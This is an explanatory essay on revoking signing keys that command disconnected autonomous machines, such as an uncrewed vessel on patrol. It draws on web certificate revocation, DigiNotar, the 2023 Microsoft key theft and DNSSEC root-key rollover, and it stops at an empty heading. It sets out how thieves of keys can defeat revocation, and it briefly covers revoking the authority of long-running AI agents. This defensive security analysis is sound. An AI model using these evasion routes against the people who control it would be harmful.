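# Revoking the keys that command autonomous systems out of contact

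## What does revoking a command key mean when the machine cannot be reached?

In public-key cryptography, revoking a key means declaring it or its certificate invalid before its planned end date. If a machine takes orders by signed message, whoever holds the signing key can command it. If a thief copies that key, the owner can revoke it within minutes of finding out, but this only changes the owner's records. A machine with no link to those records keeps accepting commands the thief signs until something on board makes it stop.

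### How a machine checks an order

Public-key cryptography uses pairs of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Software combines the private key with an order to compute a signature, a number that anyone can test with the public key. If somebody changes even one letter of the order, the test fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The command key is the private key whose signature makes an order valid. The verifier is whoever runs the test, which here is the machine.

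A passing test shows which key signed the order, but not whose key it is. To establish that, the machine needs a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder, with a scope and an end date. An issuing authority signs the certificate and can later revoke it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the internet's version of this scheme. A client starts with a few preinstalled public keys and verifies every other key through a chain of certificates, in which each authority signs for the next one down. The preinstalled keys, which the machine trusts without further proof, are called root keys or trust anchors.

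The machine starts from the root key, verifies the signature and dates on each certificate in the chain, and then uses the public key in the last certificate to verify the order. It can do all this alone, but it cannot find out alone whether the authority has revoked a certificate since signing it. In the scheme Cooper and colleagues describe, the authority regularly publishes a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed and dated list of the certificates it has revoked, and the client has to fetch a "suitably recent" copy. If the list comes out weekly, even a connected client may learn of a revocation up to a week late. *SoK* (2024), a study of identity systems in which people carry their own credentials, also finds that a verifier without a network can still check signatures but can no longer consult the revocation registries. It considers this acceptable in many cases if the verifier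 connects now and then to update its local copy, but a machine that is out of contact for months cannot do that.

### What the machine holds, and why anyone revokes

People use a machine's "credentials" loosely to mean several things that revocation affects differently. One is the set of public keys the machine obeys, which consists of the root key and any keys it can trace back to the root. Revoking a command key is meant to shrink this set, so the revocation has to reach the machine.

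The machine may also have its own identity key, a private key it uses to prove which machine it is. Revoking this key does not stop the machine, but it is much easier than revoking a command key because the parties who need to know are those who receive the machine's reports, and they are usually on a network.

A machine can also have standing authority, which is permission already given to keep acting without new orders. One example is a patrol plan that the shore crew loaded before departure, which the machine can carry out for weeks without checking another signature.

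Cooper and colleagues mention the two ordinary reasons for revoking a key: someone has compromised the private key, or an employee has left. In military terms, a thief has the command key, or a dismissed commander still has it. Their examples omit a third case, in which the rightful holder, still in office, uses the key to seize power. It then matters a great deal who else can revoke it. The signature on the order looks the same in all three cases, but the cases differ in which of the commander's earlier orders the owner still wants the machine to follow.

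### A 60-day patrol

An uncrewed vessel leaves on day 0 for a 60-day patrol and has no contact with shore. It carries a root key, a patrol plan, and a certificate for its commander's key, valid to day 60. On day 9 a thief copies the command key. Staff on shore find out and revoke it on day 10, but the revocation does not reach the vessel. The vessel's radio still works, so anyone who brings a transmitter close enough, including the thief and the commander, can send it an order.

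The exposure window runs from the revocation until the vessel stops accepting the key. If only the certificate's expiry stops it, the window is 50 days. The window excludes the day between theft and revocation, which no method of spreading revocations can shorten. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) makes the same distinction with the example of a dismissed employee. It sets aside the delay before the central records show the dismissal and studies the delay that follows, when the records are correct but a distant checkpoint still lists the employee as active.

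### Two worlds with the same messages

On day 20 the vessel receives a validly signed order to leave its patrol area and sail to a given position. Two different sequences of events could have led to this order.

1. In one world the thief stole the key on day 9, shore revoked it on day 10, and the order comes from the thief.
2. In the other world nobody stole the key and nobody revoked it, and the order comes from the commander.
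3. The vessel has the same software, stored keys and clock reading in both worlds, and it has received the same messages, down to the last bit.
4. Its response depends on those things and on nothing else, so it responds identically in both.
5. If it obeys, it obeys a revoked key in the thief's world. If it refuses, it refuses a valid key in the commander's.

Computer scientists call this an indistinguishability argument, and they have used arguments of the same form to prove many limits on what networked machines can do. Neither better software on the vessel nor randomizing its decision removes the problem. A vessel that obeys with probability *p* must use the same *p* in both worlds, so its two error probabilities, obeying the thief (*p*) and refusing the commander (1 − *p*), always add up to one, and the designer can only choose how to divide the error between them.

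A thief's orders would often look odd, and the designer can have the vessel refuse odd orders. But a vessel that never accepts an order to leave its patrol area refuses it from the commander as well as from the thief. The same trade-off applies to each order that either of them might plausibly send.

A verifier that cannot learn whether a credential has been revoked can either accept it, which is called soft-fail, or refuse it, which is called hard-fail. Web browsers long preferred soft-fail, but ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) pointed out that it lets an attacker close to the user defeat revocation by blocking the check. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), on software agents that act for institutions, argues firmly for refusal. It holds that work should pause when the authority is out of reach, because letting agents act on stored permissions "trades a visible outage for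 silent institutional divergence". That argument is persuasive where a pause delays an office by some hours. Hard-fail is not obviously the cautious option at sea, though, because a vessel that refuses its commander may be refusing a recall, and meanwhile it continues with whatever it was doing.

Operators on shore also cannot tell whether the vessel has stopped honouring the key. Waiting for confirmation does not solve this because, as Parakhin (2026) notes in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, a scheme in which every holder must confirm a revocation will hang, or fail open, as soon as one holder is offline. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set a stricter rule for shutting down agents whose work has spread across many services. A remote service counts as closed only if it offers a sound way to query it, a barrier against the old permission, an enforced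 expiry, or a final receipt. Otherwise its status is "indeterminate", however long the silence lasts. When a vessel has no link, only expiry can help operators on shore judge whether the key still works, and only if someone arranged it before departure.

### Limiting the age of the evidence

The argument requires the messages to be identical, and a designer has some control over whether they are. The vessel gains nothing by looking for a revocation notice among the messages that come with an order, because the sender decides what to include. *Application of Public Ledgers to Revocation in Distributed Access Control* (2016) points out that in access control generally, a requester can leave out negative information, so the verifier needs some independent way to establish that none exists.

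The remedy is to require the sender to accompany every order with a freshness proof, which is recent signed evidence that the command key was still valid at a stated time. The vessel refuses any order without one. The issuing authority signs these proofs on request and stops once it has revoked the key. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (2016) describes a design of this kind, in which the holder of a credential must obtain a "discharge" from a named third party before making a request. The third party issues the discharge, which can be short-lived, only if the credential has not been revoked. The verifier then only has to check that the discharge is present and valid.

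Let *t*_now be the time on the vessel's clock, *t*_stamp the time in the proof, and δ the greatest age the vessel tolerates. It accepts an order only if

|*t*_now − *t*_stamp| ≤ δ,

which is the form the rule takes in a patent, *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*. Say δ is two days. The newest proof the thief can obtain dates from just before the revocation on day 10, so the thief's orders stop working on day 12, and the exposure window for new orders shrinks from 50 days to 2. The commander, meanwhile, gets a replacement key and a new certificate. The vessel has never encountered that key, but it can verify the certificate from its root key.

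| Order reaches the vessel | Sender | Newest proof the sender can attach | Response with δ = 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 11 | Thief | Day 10 | Obeys |
| Day 13 | Thief | Day 10 | Refuses |
| Day 13 | Commander, replacement key | Day 13 | Obeys |
| Day 20 | Commander, replacement key; a boat took five days to bring the order within range | Day 15 | Refuses |

The last row shows the rule's drawback. δ has to be longer than the time an order takes to arrive, and every day the designer adds to allow for a slow courier gives the thief another day to act. Within the last δ days the vessel still cannot tell the two worlds apart, so the dilemma is smaller but remains. The rule also assumes a clock that the thief cannot turn back.

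Krishnan and colleagues define two versions of such a rule in formal logic, one stricter than the other. Weak stale-safety requires that the latest check with the central server showed the action to be authorized, even if that check came before the request. Strong stale-safety requires a check after the request and before the action. Each also has a timed version, which limits the age of the check and of the request. They find the weak property usable for reading documents offline but risky for changing them, since other people may rely on a bad change before anyone can undo it. Ordering a vessel to go somewhere is much more like changing a document than reading one, which would be a reason to require the strong property. But a vessel without a link cannot contact the server after an order arrives. Under strong stale-safety the patrol would have to refuse every order, so the timed weak property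 is about the best available.

A designer can also limit how many times a credential can be used, instead of how many days it lasts. Krishnan and colleagues cap how often a machine may use its stored permissions before it has to refresh them, partly because a secure clock may be impractical offline. Parakhin proves that if a credential allows *n* operations before its holder must return to the authority, a revoked holder can perform at most *n* more, however fast it works. Under a time limit, a faster holder can do more damage. In simulations of agents performing 100 operations per time step, a time-limited credential allowed 6,000 unauthorized operations and a budget of 50 allowed 50. Those numbers follow almost directly from the definitions, so the simulation adds little to the proof. Stabell-Kulo (1999), writing about a system whose users often work disconnected, describes a certificate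 that is valid only once. On the patrol, a budget would limit how many orders the thief could get through but not when, and a single order may be enough to do harm.

### New orders and standing authority

A freshness proof can accompany a new order, but the vessel receives none for the patrol plan it is already carrying out. On day 30 it has received no message since departure, whether or not shore has revoked the key, so it will either continue in both cases or stop in both.

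Zhu and Wang show how easy this is to miss even when every system is online. In their example, an agent's task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the credential, and sees the local process exit. A remote worker can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a real transaction, because that step may no longer check the credential. They cite earlier research on usage control, which requires permission to hold throughout an activity, not only when it is requested.

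The same thing leaves a gap in the two-day rule. Suppose that on day 11 the thief gets one order through, telling the vessel to hold position off a foreign port until day 60. From day 12 the vessel accepts no new orders from the thief, but it keeps following this one for another 49 days unless the commander gets a transmitter within range and countermands it.

Krishnan and colleagues treat continued access as the lesser danger. In their system, a removed member who is offline may keep reading documents that were in the group at the last refresh, but not those added since. The member was already entitled to the older documents, so little secrecy is lost. This reasoning does not carry over well to a vessel, which takes new actions every day it continues to operate.

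A vessel out of contact loses its standing authority only if its permission expires on its own or depends on a signal that must keep arriving. Either arrangement also stops a vessel whose commander's key is safe, for instance when a storm has brought down the transmitter on shore. Whether that is worth accepting depends on why the owner might need to revoke the key. After a theft, the owner still wants the plan loaded on day 0, so halting it gains nothing unless the thief has already replaced it. If the commander loaded that plan as part of a coup, the plan itself is the danger, and the vessel will keep carrying it out even if it correctly refuses every later order.

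## Why did revocation lists and online checks fail on the web?

Web browsers have an easier version of the vessel's problem because they are almost always online when they need to check a certificate. Even so, for years an attacker could trick most browsers into accepting a revoked certificate.

On the web, the key belongs to a website and the browser is the verifier, the role the vessel has on patrol. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site sends its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A thief with a copy of that key can pose as the site until the certificate expires or the browser detects that it has been revoked.

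### Lists and queries

Revoking a certificate does not change the certificate itself, and the only record, as APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains, is an entry in the authority's certificate revocation list (CRL). The CRL gives the serial number and revocation time of every revoked certificate that has not yet expired. It also has an issue date and a next-update date, by which the authority expects to publish the next list. To check a certificate, the browser finds the list's address in the certificate, downloads the list, verifies the authority's signature and the dates, and looks for the certificate's serial number.

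A browser may store a revocation list and reuse it until its next-update date. APNIC examined a list that Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of web certificates, signed on 22 April 2026. It held 1,562 serial numbers, and its next update was due on 1 May. A browser that stored it on the first day could have gone nine days without learning of a new revocation. A serial number's absence from a list shows only that the authority had not revoked the certificate when it signed the list.

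With OCSP, the browser sends the authority's server the serial number of one certificate and gets back a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The reply states when the status was correct and by when newer information will be available, so the browser can store replies too. Authorities can prepare replies in advance, usually from their latest CRL, so an "online" check may return a status that is days old. APNIC's example reply was valid for a week.

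OCSP saves the browser from downloading a long revocation list, but it delays each new connection. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) reported a median of about 300 milliseconds for successful checks and a mean of nearly a second. OCSP also reveals to the certificate authority which sites each user visits.

### Why browsers let certificates through

When a status server did not answer, nearly every browser soft-failed, meaning it went ahead with the connection anyway. Adam Langley of Google explains why in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014). Connections to status servers sometimes fail for innocent reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often shows guests a secure login page while blocking everything else, including the status server, so a strict browser might never get past the login. And if all browsers were strict, anyone who knocked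 out one certificate authority's status server could take down many of the sites it had certified.

Langley had tested the effect of soft-fail in 2011 with a proxy that passed on secure web traffic but returned an error to every revocation check, as ImperialViolet reports. Internet Explorer 8 and Safari loaded the sites with no sign of trouble. Firefox stopped showing an extra identity mark on one site, and Chrome on Windows showed a small warning that he suspected many people would ignore.

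Langley compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because a thief in a position to use a stolen website key can also block the status queries. To use the key, the thief has to get into the path between the user and the site, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point, working inside the user's internet provider, or controlling a country's cables.

A thief might instead operate near the website's servers, or tamper with the records that turn the site's name into a network address. This thief may be unable to interfere with the user's queries, and in 2011 Langley conceded that revocation works in this case. By 2014 he had changed his mind. The thief can save a "good" reply from before the revocation and send it with the certificate, and browsers will accept it for days. Anyone who controls a site's traffic can also pass the tests that authorities use to confirm ownership,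 and can get new certificates from one authority after another while the real owner is still trying to get the old ones revoked.

Soft-fail checks work against some attackers, so Langley's verdict that they are "completely useless" is a little too strong. Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, points out that they work against a fraudster who has a certificate for a look-alike name such as paypol.com but doesn't control the victim's connection. Langley himself makes an exception for signed software. A thief can email somebody a malicious program without being able to block that person's status queries, so even a soft-fail check makes the attack much harder.

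### The case for refusing

Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, thought browsers should hard-fail, meaning refuse to connect when they can't get revocation information. A refusal warns the user of a real risk, and it might push customers to demand better service from unreliable authorities. They didn't consider outages a decisive objection, because browsers can store revocation lists and OCSP replies, and authorities can distribute them through content delivery networks, which keep copies of web files on servers around the world.

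Authorities increasingly used such networks, which created a new weak point. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) found that a single company, Akamai, served 62% of all revocation responses. If every browser had been strict, a fault at Akamai could have stopped a large part of the web.

Even well-engineered OCSP servers can fail. *Google's Certificate Revocation Server Is Down* (agwa.name, 2018) reports that Google's own OCSP server stopped answering for about two days in January 2018. The effect was probably very small, because Chrome did not use OCSP and the other large browsers soft-failed. But one user, whose browser was set to hard-fail, could not open any Google site. If hard-fail had been the default, the outage would have cut off some of the most visited sites in the world. Browser makers understandably declined to make it the default, because every user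 would have felt the outages and presumably few would ever have encountered a thief with a stolen website key.

Hard-fail is more practical where one organization runs both the clients and the status server. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) describes an optional setting that makes Edge treat a certificate issued under a company's own root key as invalid if the revocation check does not complete. The company can maintain its own status server, and its own users are the ones affected when that server fails. The owner of a fleet of vessels has similar control, but the vessels have no link over which to run the check.

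### Heartbleed and the measurements of 2014 and 2015

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, which many web servers used for secure connections. An attacker who sent a malformed message could read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private key, without leaving a trace. Owners of affected servers therefore had to assume their keys had been stolen. They needed to fix the software, get a certificate for a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

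Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, used the Heartbleed bug as a natural experiment. From roughly weekly internet scans, they identified certificates for the million most popular domains and found 107,712 that vulnerable servers had used. Three weeks after the bug was announced, owners had replaced only 27% of these and revoked fewer than 13%. Even owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, and about 4% of their replacements used the same, possibly stolen, key.

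People caused most of this delay. Revocations dropped every weekend, even right after the Heartbleed announcement. Yet 95% of the CRLs were less than a day old when the researchers downloaded them, so authorities could publish new revocations daily. On the 60-day patrol, shore staff revoke the stolen key one day after the theft. The response to Heartbleed suggests one day may be optimistic, although a website owner who fears a leak has less reason to hurry than a fleet owner who knows of one.

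Liu and colleagues then studied revocation from website owners through to browsers. They took 74 scans made between October 2013 and March 2015 and kept the 5.07 million website certificates that had been valid at some point. From October 2014, they also downloaded all 2,800 associated CRLs every day. Owners had revoked over 8% of the unexpired certificates, mostly because of Heartbleed, up from a little over 1% before the bug.

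Half of the revocation lists were under 900 bytes, but these small lists covered few certificates. To check the median certificate, a browser would have had to download a 51 KB list. The largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB and had more than 2.6 million entries. An OCSP query and reply typically totaled less than 1 KB.

The researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system, using their own certificates and 244 test cases. In these cases, they revoked different certificates in the chain or made the status server unreachable. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation. On the desktop, only Internet Explorer 11 refused a website's certificate outright when it could not learn the certificate's status, while version 10 showed an alert.

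Both studies are dated, because their percentages come from the months after an unusual bug and browser makers have since rebuilt much of what Liu and colleagues tested.

### Stapling

One fix, called stapling, was to have the website fetch the OCSP reply and send it with its certificate. The browser no longer needs a separate query, and the authority no longer learns who is visiting the site. The freshness proof on the patrol works the same way, with the sender of the order in place of the website.

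Stapling alone does not stop a thief, who can leave out the reply and count on soft-fail. Engineers therefore designed must-staple, a certificate marker that requires the browser to refuse the certificate unless a valid reply comes with it. The thief can then only replay the last "good" reply from before the revocation. Mutton notes that industry rules let such a reply stay valid for up to ten days, which corresponds to a δ of ten days in the vessel's rule.

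Few websites adopted stapling. In 2015 Liu and colleagues found that only 3% of certificates were on servers that supported it. Requesting must-staple also added a risk, because a long outage at the certificate authority would leave the site with no reply to send and make it unreachable. Let's Encrypt wrote in *Ending OCSP* that a very small percentage of its subscribers requested must-staple, and it set 7 May 2025 as the date from which all such requests would fail.

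### Pushed lists

For Chrome, Google instead collects the authorities' CRLs, selects some of the revocations, and pushes the selection, called a CRLSet, to every copy of the browser through the update mechanism. This allowed a quick response to incidents such as the one at the Dutch authority DigiNotar. A thief can defeat an online query by blocking it during the attack, but as Langley argued when Google introduced CRLSets, defeating a pushed list requires blocking the victim's updates from the moment of revocation onwards.

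The CRLSet leaves out nearly all revocations. Liu and colleagues found that it contained 0.35% of them in 2015. In August 2025, Mozilla's *CRLite* put the share at about 1%, or 35,000 out of 4 million, in a 600 kB file.

The partial coverage of CRLSets would matter less if Google could reliably pick out the dangerous revocations. It hoped to leave out routine ones, such as those of sites that had changed their certificates. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) cites a Google engineer's statement that since 2024 CRLSets have also covered certificates revoked for "key compromise", and that Chrome should block these within 24 to 48 hours. But Google can identify these certificates only if somebody records the reason for revoking them. According to Mozilla, roughly half of all revocations have no specified reason, and Zhang and colleagues found that even among revocations prompted by Heartbleed,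 only about 1.2% were labelled as key compromise.

Mozilla's system for Firefox, CRLite, avoids the selection by compressing all known revocations into a file small enough to push. This is possible because public logs record the certificates that authorities issue for websites, so Mozilla's servers know almost every certificate a browser might meet, whether revoked or valid. The version Schanck describes has two stages:

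1. The servers build a filter that flags every revoked certificate and, by accident, a fraction 2^(−*k*) of the valid ones.
2. They run the filter over all the valid certificates to find the false alarms, and then build a second table that separates these from the revoked certificates.

On 31 October 2024 the servers counted 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones. With *k* = 6, the first stage would wrongly flag one in 64 valid certificates, or about 14 million. The second stage would correct those errors, so the browser gets an exact answer for every certificate the servers included.

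There is a limit to how small such a file can be. To single out *r* revoked certificates among *n*, if revocations fall at random, takes about *n* × *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

For the October numbers, this limit is about 8.8 MB, but Schanck's file was only 7.0 MB. He got below the limit because revocations are not random. Some issuers revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others, and he encodes each issuer's certificates separately.

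By August 2025, according to Mozilla, Firefox users were downloading an average of 300 kB of CRLite data a day, through a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and smaller updates in between. Firefox refreshed its copy every 12 hours. The CRLs behind this data came to 300 MB. CRLite has been on by default in desktop Firefox since version 137, and Mozilla later prepared a rollout for Android. In Schanck's evaluation, the CRLite file had information on 93% of the certificates that users of Firefox's test version encountered, and he believes most of the missing ones were very new.

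### The end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in CRLs. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who was visiting which site, but it could have kept some by accident, and the law could compel an authority to collect them. The service also took considerable resources, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025. Google Trust Services, Google's certificate authority, planned to drop OCSP too, but postponed the date to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

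In late 2026, the main browsers get revocation data in quite different ways. Chrome relies on CRLSets and, according to The Chromium Projects, does not generally make online checks, though an administrator can enable them. Firefox uses CRLite, and Mozilla planned to stop OCSP queries from version 142 for domain-validated certificates, for which the authority confirms only control of the site's name. APNIC's April 2026 overview still lists Firefox as making OCSP queries, but Mozilla is the better source on its own browser.

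Safari's behaviour is the least clear. APNIC lists it as using OCSP, by query and stapling. *Information on macOS tracking/updating of CRLs*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes Safari on a fresh installation accepting a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate that Chrome and Firefox usually blocked. This is one developer's report about one test site, and Apple may have changed this behaviour since. Still, a browser that depends on OCSP would be expected to behave this way if the authority had shut down its OCSP server.

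APNIC calls the current state of revocation "same-week service in a nanosecond world". That is about right for a CRL that browsers may store for nine days, but too harsh for CRLite, which updates twice a day. Authorities are also shortening certificate lifetimes, partly to limit how long a missed revocation can do harm.

### What carries over to the vessel

A stored list works without a link. Mutton notes that a browser that downloaded a CRL on a trusted network will still reject the certificates on it after moving to a hostile network, whatever the attacker blocks there. The vessel can likewise leave port with the latest list and refuse every key on it. Size caused much trouble on the web but hardly matters here. Liu and colleagues found that an entry averages 38 bytes, so a list covering a handful of command keys would need a few hundred bytes plus a signature. Privacy is also a minor obstacle,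 since the owner is entitled to know which keys its own vessel is checking.

But the list goes out of date. Suppose the vessel leaves with a list like the one APNIC examined, signed on day 0, with the next update due on day 9. When the key is revoked on day 10, the vessel's list doesn't include the revocation and has already expired. For the rest of the patrol, the vessel either soft-fails and accepts the thief's commands, or hard-fails and rejects the commander's as well. The authority could instead sign a list that is valid for the whole patrol, but that list would still not include the day 10 revocation.

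A vessel with no link also loses the protection that Chrome gets from pushed updates, because a thief doesn't have to keep blocking them as he would on the web. Langley's exception for signed software may help if the link is intermittent. If an order arrives by local radio while a satellite link is working, a status check would force the thief to jam the satellite link too.

Browsers also have the advantage of being online when they need to check a website's certificate, because they check it while connecting to the site. If a laptop is off for two months, its list goes stale, but its browser visits no websites in that time and can fetch a new list within hours of reconnecting. The vessel has to judge orders from nearby transmitters while it is cut off from shore, and near the end of the patrol its list is almost 60 days old.

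## What happens when the key to be revoked is the root key?

When shore staff revoked the commander's key, the issuing authority signed the revocation, and any vessel that received it could trace that signature back to the root key. The root key has no key above it to sign its revocation.

Theft of the root key also defeats the protections described so far. The thief can certify his own command key and his own issuing authority, which can then sign freshness proofs with today's date and empty revocation lists. The two-day limit on the age of a proof, which shut out the thief of a command key on day 12, therefore never shuts out the thief of a root key. He can also revoke the real commander's key.

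A stolen root key can still sign one message that is safe to accept, which is its own revocation. Either the owner signed it and wants the key revoked, or a thief has the key, and revocation is right in both cases. But this leaves the vessel with no trusted key, and the revoked key can't authenticate a successor, because the thief could sign one just as easily. The replacement has to come through a second key that the vessel already holds, a software update signed with an unrelated key, or a technician who installs it in person.

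### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted. In the summer of 2011 an intruder got into its network and used its servers to issue false certificates for hundreds of websites, including Google and Skype. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that someone used the certificates for almost two months to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government about the attack.

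Late in August an Iranian user posted on a forum that Chrome had warned him about a certificate. Chrome had extra protection built in for Google's mail service, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center's timeline. DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate on 29 August, seven weeks after the intruder first managed to issue a false certificate.

The security company Fox-IT then investigated, and its *Interim Report* notes that the Google certificate's serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records. Nobody could therefore tell how many other certificates the intruder had issued without leaving a record, and an authority can't put a serial number it doesn't know on a revocation list. The logs couldn't reveal the number either. Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates, that the logs were generally stored on those servers, and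 that someone had tampered with them.

Online status checks didn't help at first. A status server normally answers "good" for any certificate that is not on the revocation list, even one the authority has no record of. IBTimes' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says* dates the start of heavy query traffic about the Google certificate to 4 August. DigiNotar's server therefore presumably returned "good" to the victims' browsers for more than three weeks, and the eavesdroppers had no need to block the checks.

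On 1 September DigiNotar reversed the rule. The SANS Internet Storm Center reports that the server then answered "revoked" for every certificate it did not recognise. The new rule handles certificates missing from DigiNotar's records, but an eavesdropper could still block the query.

The browser makers had a better remedy, because they decide which authorities their software trusts. On 30 August the developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, moved to block 247 DigiNotar serial numbers and two of its intermediate certificates, which sit between a root key and the certificates of websites. Blocking an intermediate certificate stops every certificate issued under it, including any that nobody recorded, while blocking a serial number stops only one. The other browser makers also withdrew their trust in DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt.

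This remedy also affects certificates that DigiNotar issued properly. Fox-IT found unexplained serial numbers even on the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government. Browser makers therefore had no good grounds for assuming that server was uncompromised, although the government offices that depended on it had done nothing wrong. A government needs time to get certificates elsewhere, but delaying the remedy also gives the intruder more time.

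The removal worked because browsers got software updates through a second channel that did not depend on DigiNotar's keys. A vessel can have such a channel too, with updates signed by a key outside the command hierarchy, but the vessel can't receive those updates while it is out of contact on patrol.

### A Microsoft key past its retirement date

In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, read the email of over 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the US government's inquiry, found that the group had used a key Microsoft created in 2016 to forge tokens, which are signed statements that a mail server accepts as proof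 that a user has logged in.

This key worked much like a root key for the mail servers, which accepted what it signed without further proof. Microsoft had meant it to work only for consumer accounts and to be retired in March 2021. The restriction to consumer accounts failed because of a flaw in the software that validated tokens. Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024) quotes the Board as writing that, with this flaw, the stolen key opened "essentially any Exchange Online account".

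The retirement failed for a more ordinary reason. Someone had to remove the key, and Microsoft postponed this when it ran into unforeseen trouble hardening its systems for consumer keys. By 2023 Microsoft was no longer supposed to be signing new tokens with the key, but the servers still accepted its signature. To retire a key, the owner must stop signing with it and the verifiers must stop accepting it, and only the second step hinders a thief. The March 2021 date was evidently just part of a plan, unlike a certificate's end date, which takes effect without anyone's help because the verifier checks it at every use.

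Microsoft managed both the keys and the servers that checked them, so it would have had little trouble getting news of a revocation to distant machines. Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was a key to revoke. The State Department noticed odd activity in its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day it received several alerts from a rule its staff had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices, and discovered the forged tokens on 26 June. Microsoft went on to investigate 46 hypotheses about the theft, but it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key when the Board reported nine months later. The gap between theft and revocation could have been years, compared with one day on the 60-day patrol.

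### How name servers replace their root key

The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into network addresses, has the most fully documented procedure for replacing a root key on machines that the key's owner doesn't control. Internet providers and companies run resolvers, servers that look up names for their users. With an extension called DNSSEC, the holders of names sign their records so that resolvers can reject forged answers. The signatures form a chain, as certificates do. A signature from the root zone, at the top of the naming system, authenticates the key of .org, and a signature from .org authenticates the key of example.org. Each resolver that checks signatures keeps the root zone's public key as its trust anchor.

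StJohns (2007), in *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors*, describes how resolvers can replace a trust anchor without anyone visiting them. Engineers know the document as RFC 5011. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The owner adds the new key to the published set of keys and signs the set with the old key.
2. A resolver that sees the new key in a validly signed set starts a timer, normally of 30 days. If it later sees a validly signed set without the new key, it resets the timer.
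3. After the timer expires, the resolver fetches the set again. If the new key is still in it, the resolver adds that key to its trust anchors.
4. The owner starts signing with the new key.
5. The owner marks the old key with a "revoke" flag and signs the set with both keys. A resolver that sees the flag, under a signature by the old key itself, stops trusting that key immediately and permanently.

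Resolvers also have to look for changes regularly. If *T* is how long a resolver may keep a stored copy of the key set, and *S* is the time from when it fetched the signature until that signature expires, the longest gap between queries is

max(1 hour, min(15 days, *T*/2, *S*/2)).

For the root zone, *T* is 48 hours, so a resolver has to query at least once a day. The procedure never allows more than 15 days between queries, so a vessel that is silent for 60 days cannot follow it.

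### What a thief of one root key can do

Suppose a machine trusts two root keys, A and B, and a thief copies B. The thief can sign false data with B until the machine learns that B is revoked, but he can't make the machine stop trusting A. Before RFC 5011, he could have sent out a key set without A, and resolvers would have dropped A. Under RFC 5011, a key missing from the set remains valid, and revoking A requires A's private key.

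The attacker's best move is to introduce his own key, C, signed with B. The waiting period is meant to stop this, but it works only if genuine key sets also reach the machine.

| What the thief of B tries | Resolver that receives the owner's key sets | Machine that receives only the thief's |
|---|---|---|
| Signs false data with B | Accepts it until B's revocation arrives | Goes on accepting it |
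| Revokes A, or leaves it out of the set | Keeps trusting A | Keeps trusting A |
| Adds his own key C | Resets the timer whenever it sees a set without C, and stops once B is revoked | Trusts C after 30 days |

StJohns acknowledges that the waiting period does not completely solve the problem. A determined thief can intercept the genuine data on its way to a single resolver and substitute his own, and that resolver will not detect that B is stolen.

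On the patrol, the thief doesn't need to intercept anything. Suppose the vessel follows RFC 5011 and carries A and B. On day 9 the thief copies B, comes within radio range and transmits a key set containing C. Shore revokes B on day 10, but the vessel doesn't receive the revocation. On day 39, when the 30-day waiting period is over, the thief transmits the set again and the vessel adds C to its trust anchors. When the vessel comes home on day 60 and receives the revocation, it drops B and keeps C. Shore can't revoke C remotely, because that takes C's private key, so a technician has to delete it on board. The waiting period delayed the thief by a month without helping the owner. A designer adapting this procedure for isolated machines would do better to require signatures from both A and B on any new root key, or to forbid new root keys at sea.

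The procedure allows recovery as long as one trusted key is still safe. StJohns therefore suggests keeping a stand-by key that resolvers already trust but the owner doesn't normally use. The owner can lock the stand-by key's private half in a safe or split it among several people. If thieves get every key, someone has to update all the machines by hand or through another channel.

Under RFC 5011, if the owner revokes every key and no trusted key exists higher up, the resolver treats the data as unsigned and accepts it without checking. That may be tolerable for website addresses, because the internet ran on unsigned ones for decades. If the vessel followed the same rule, it would obey anyone with a transmitter.

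### The first root-key change, 2018

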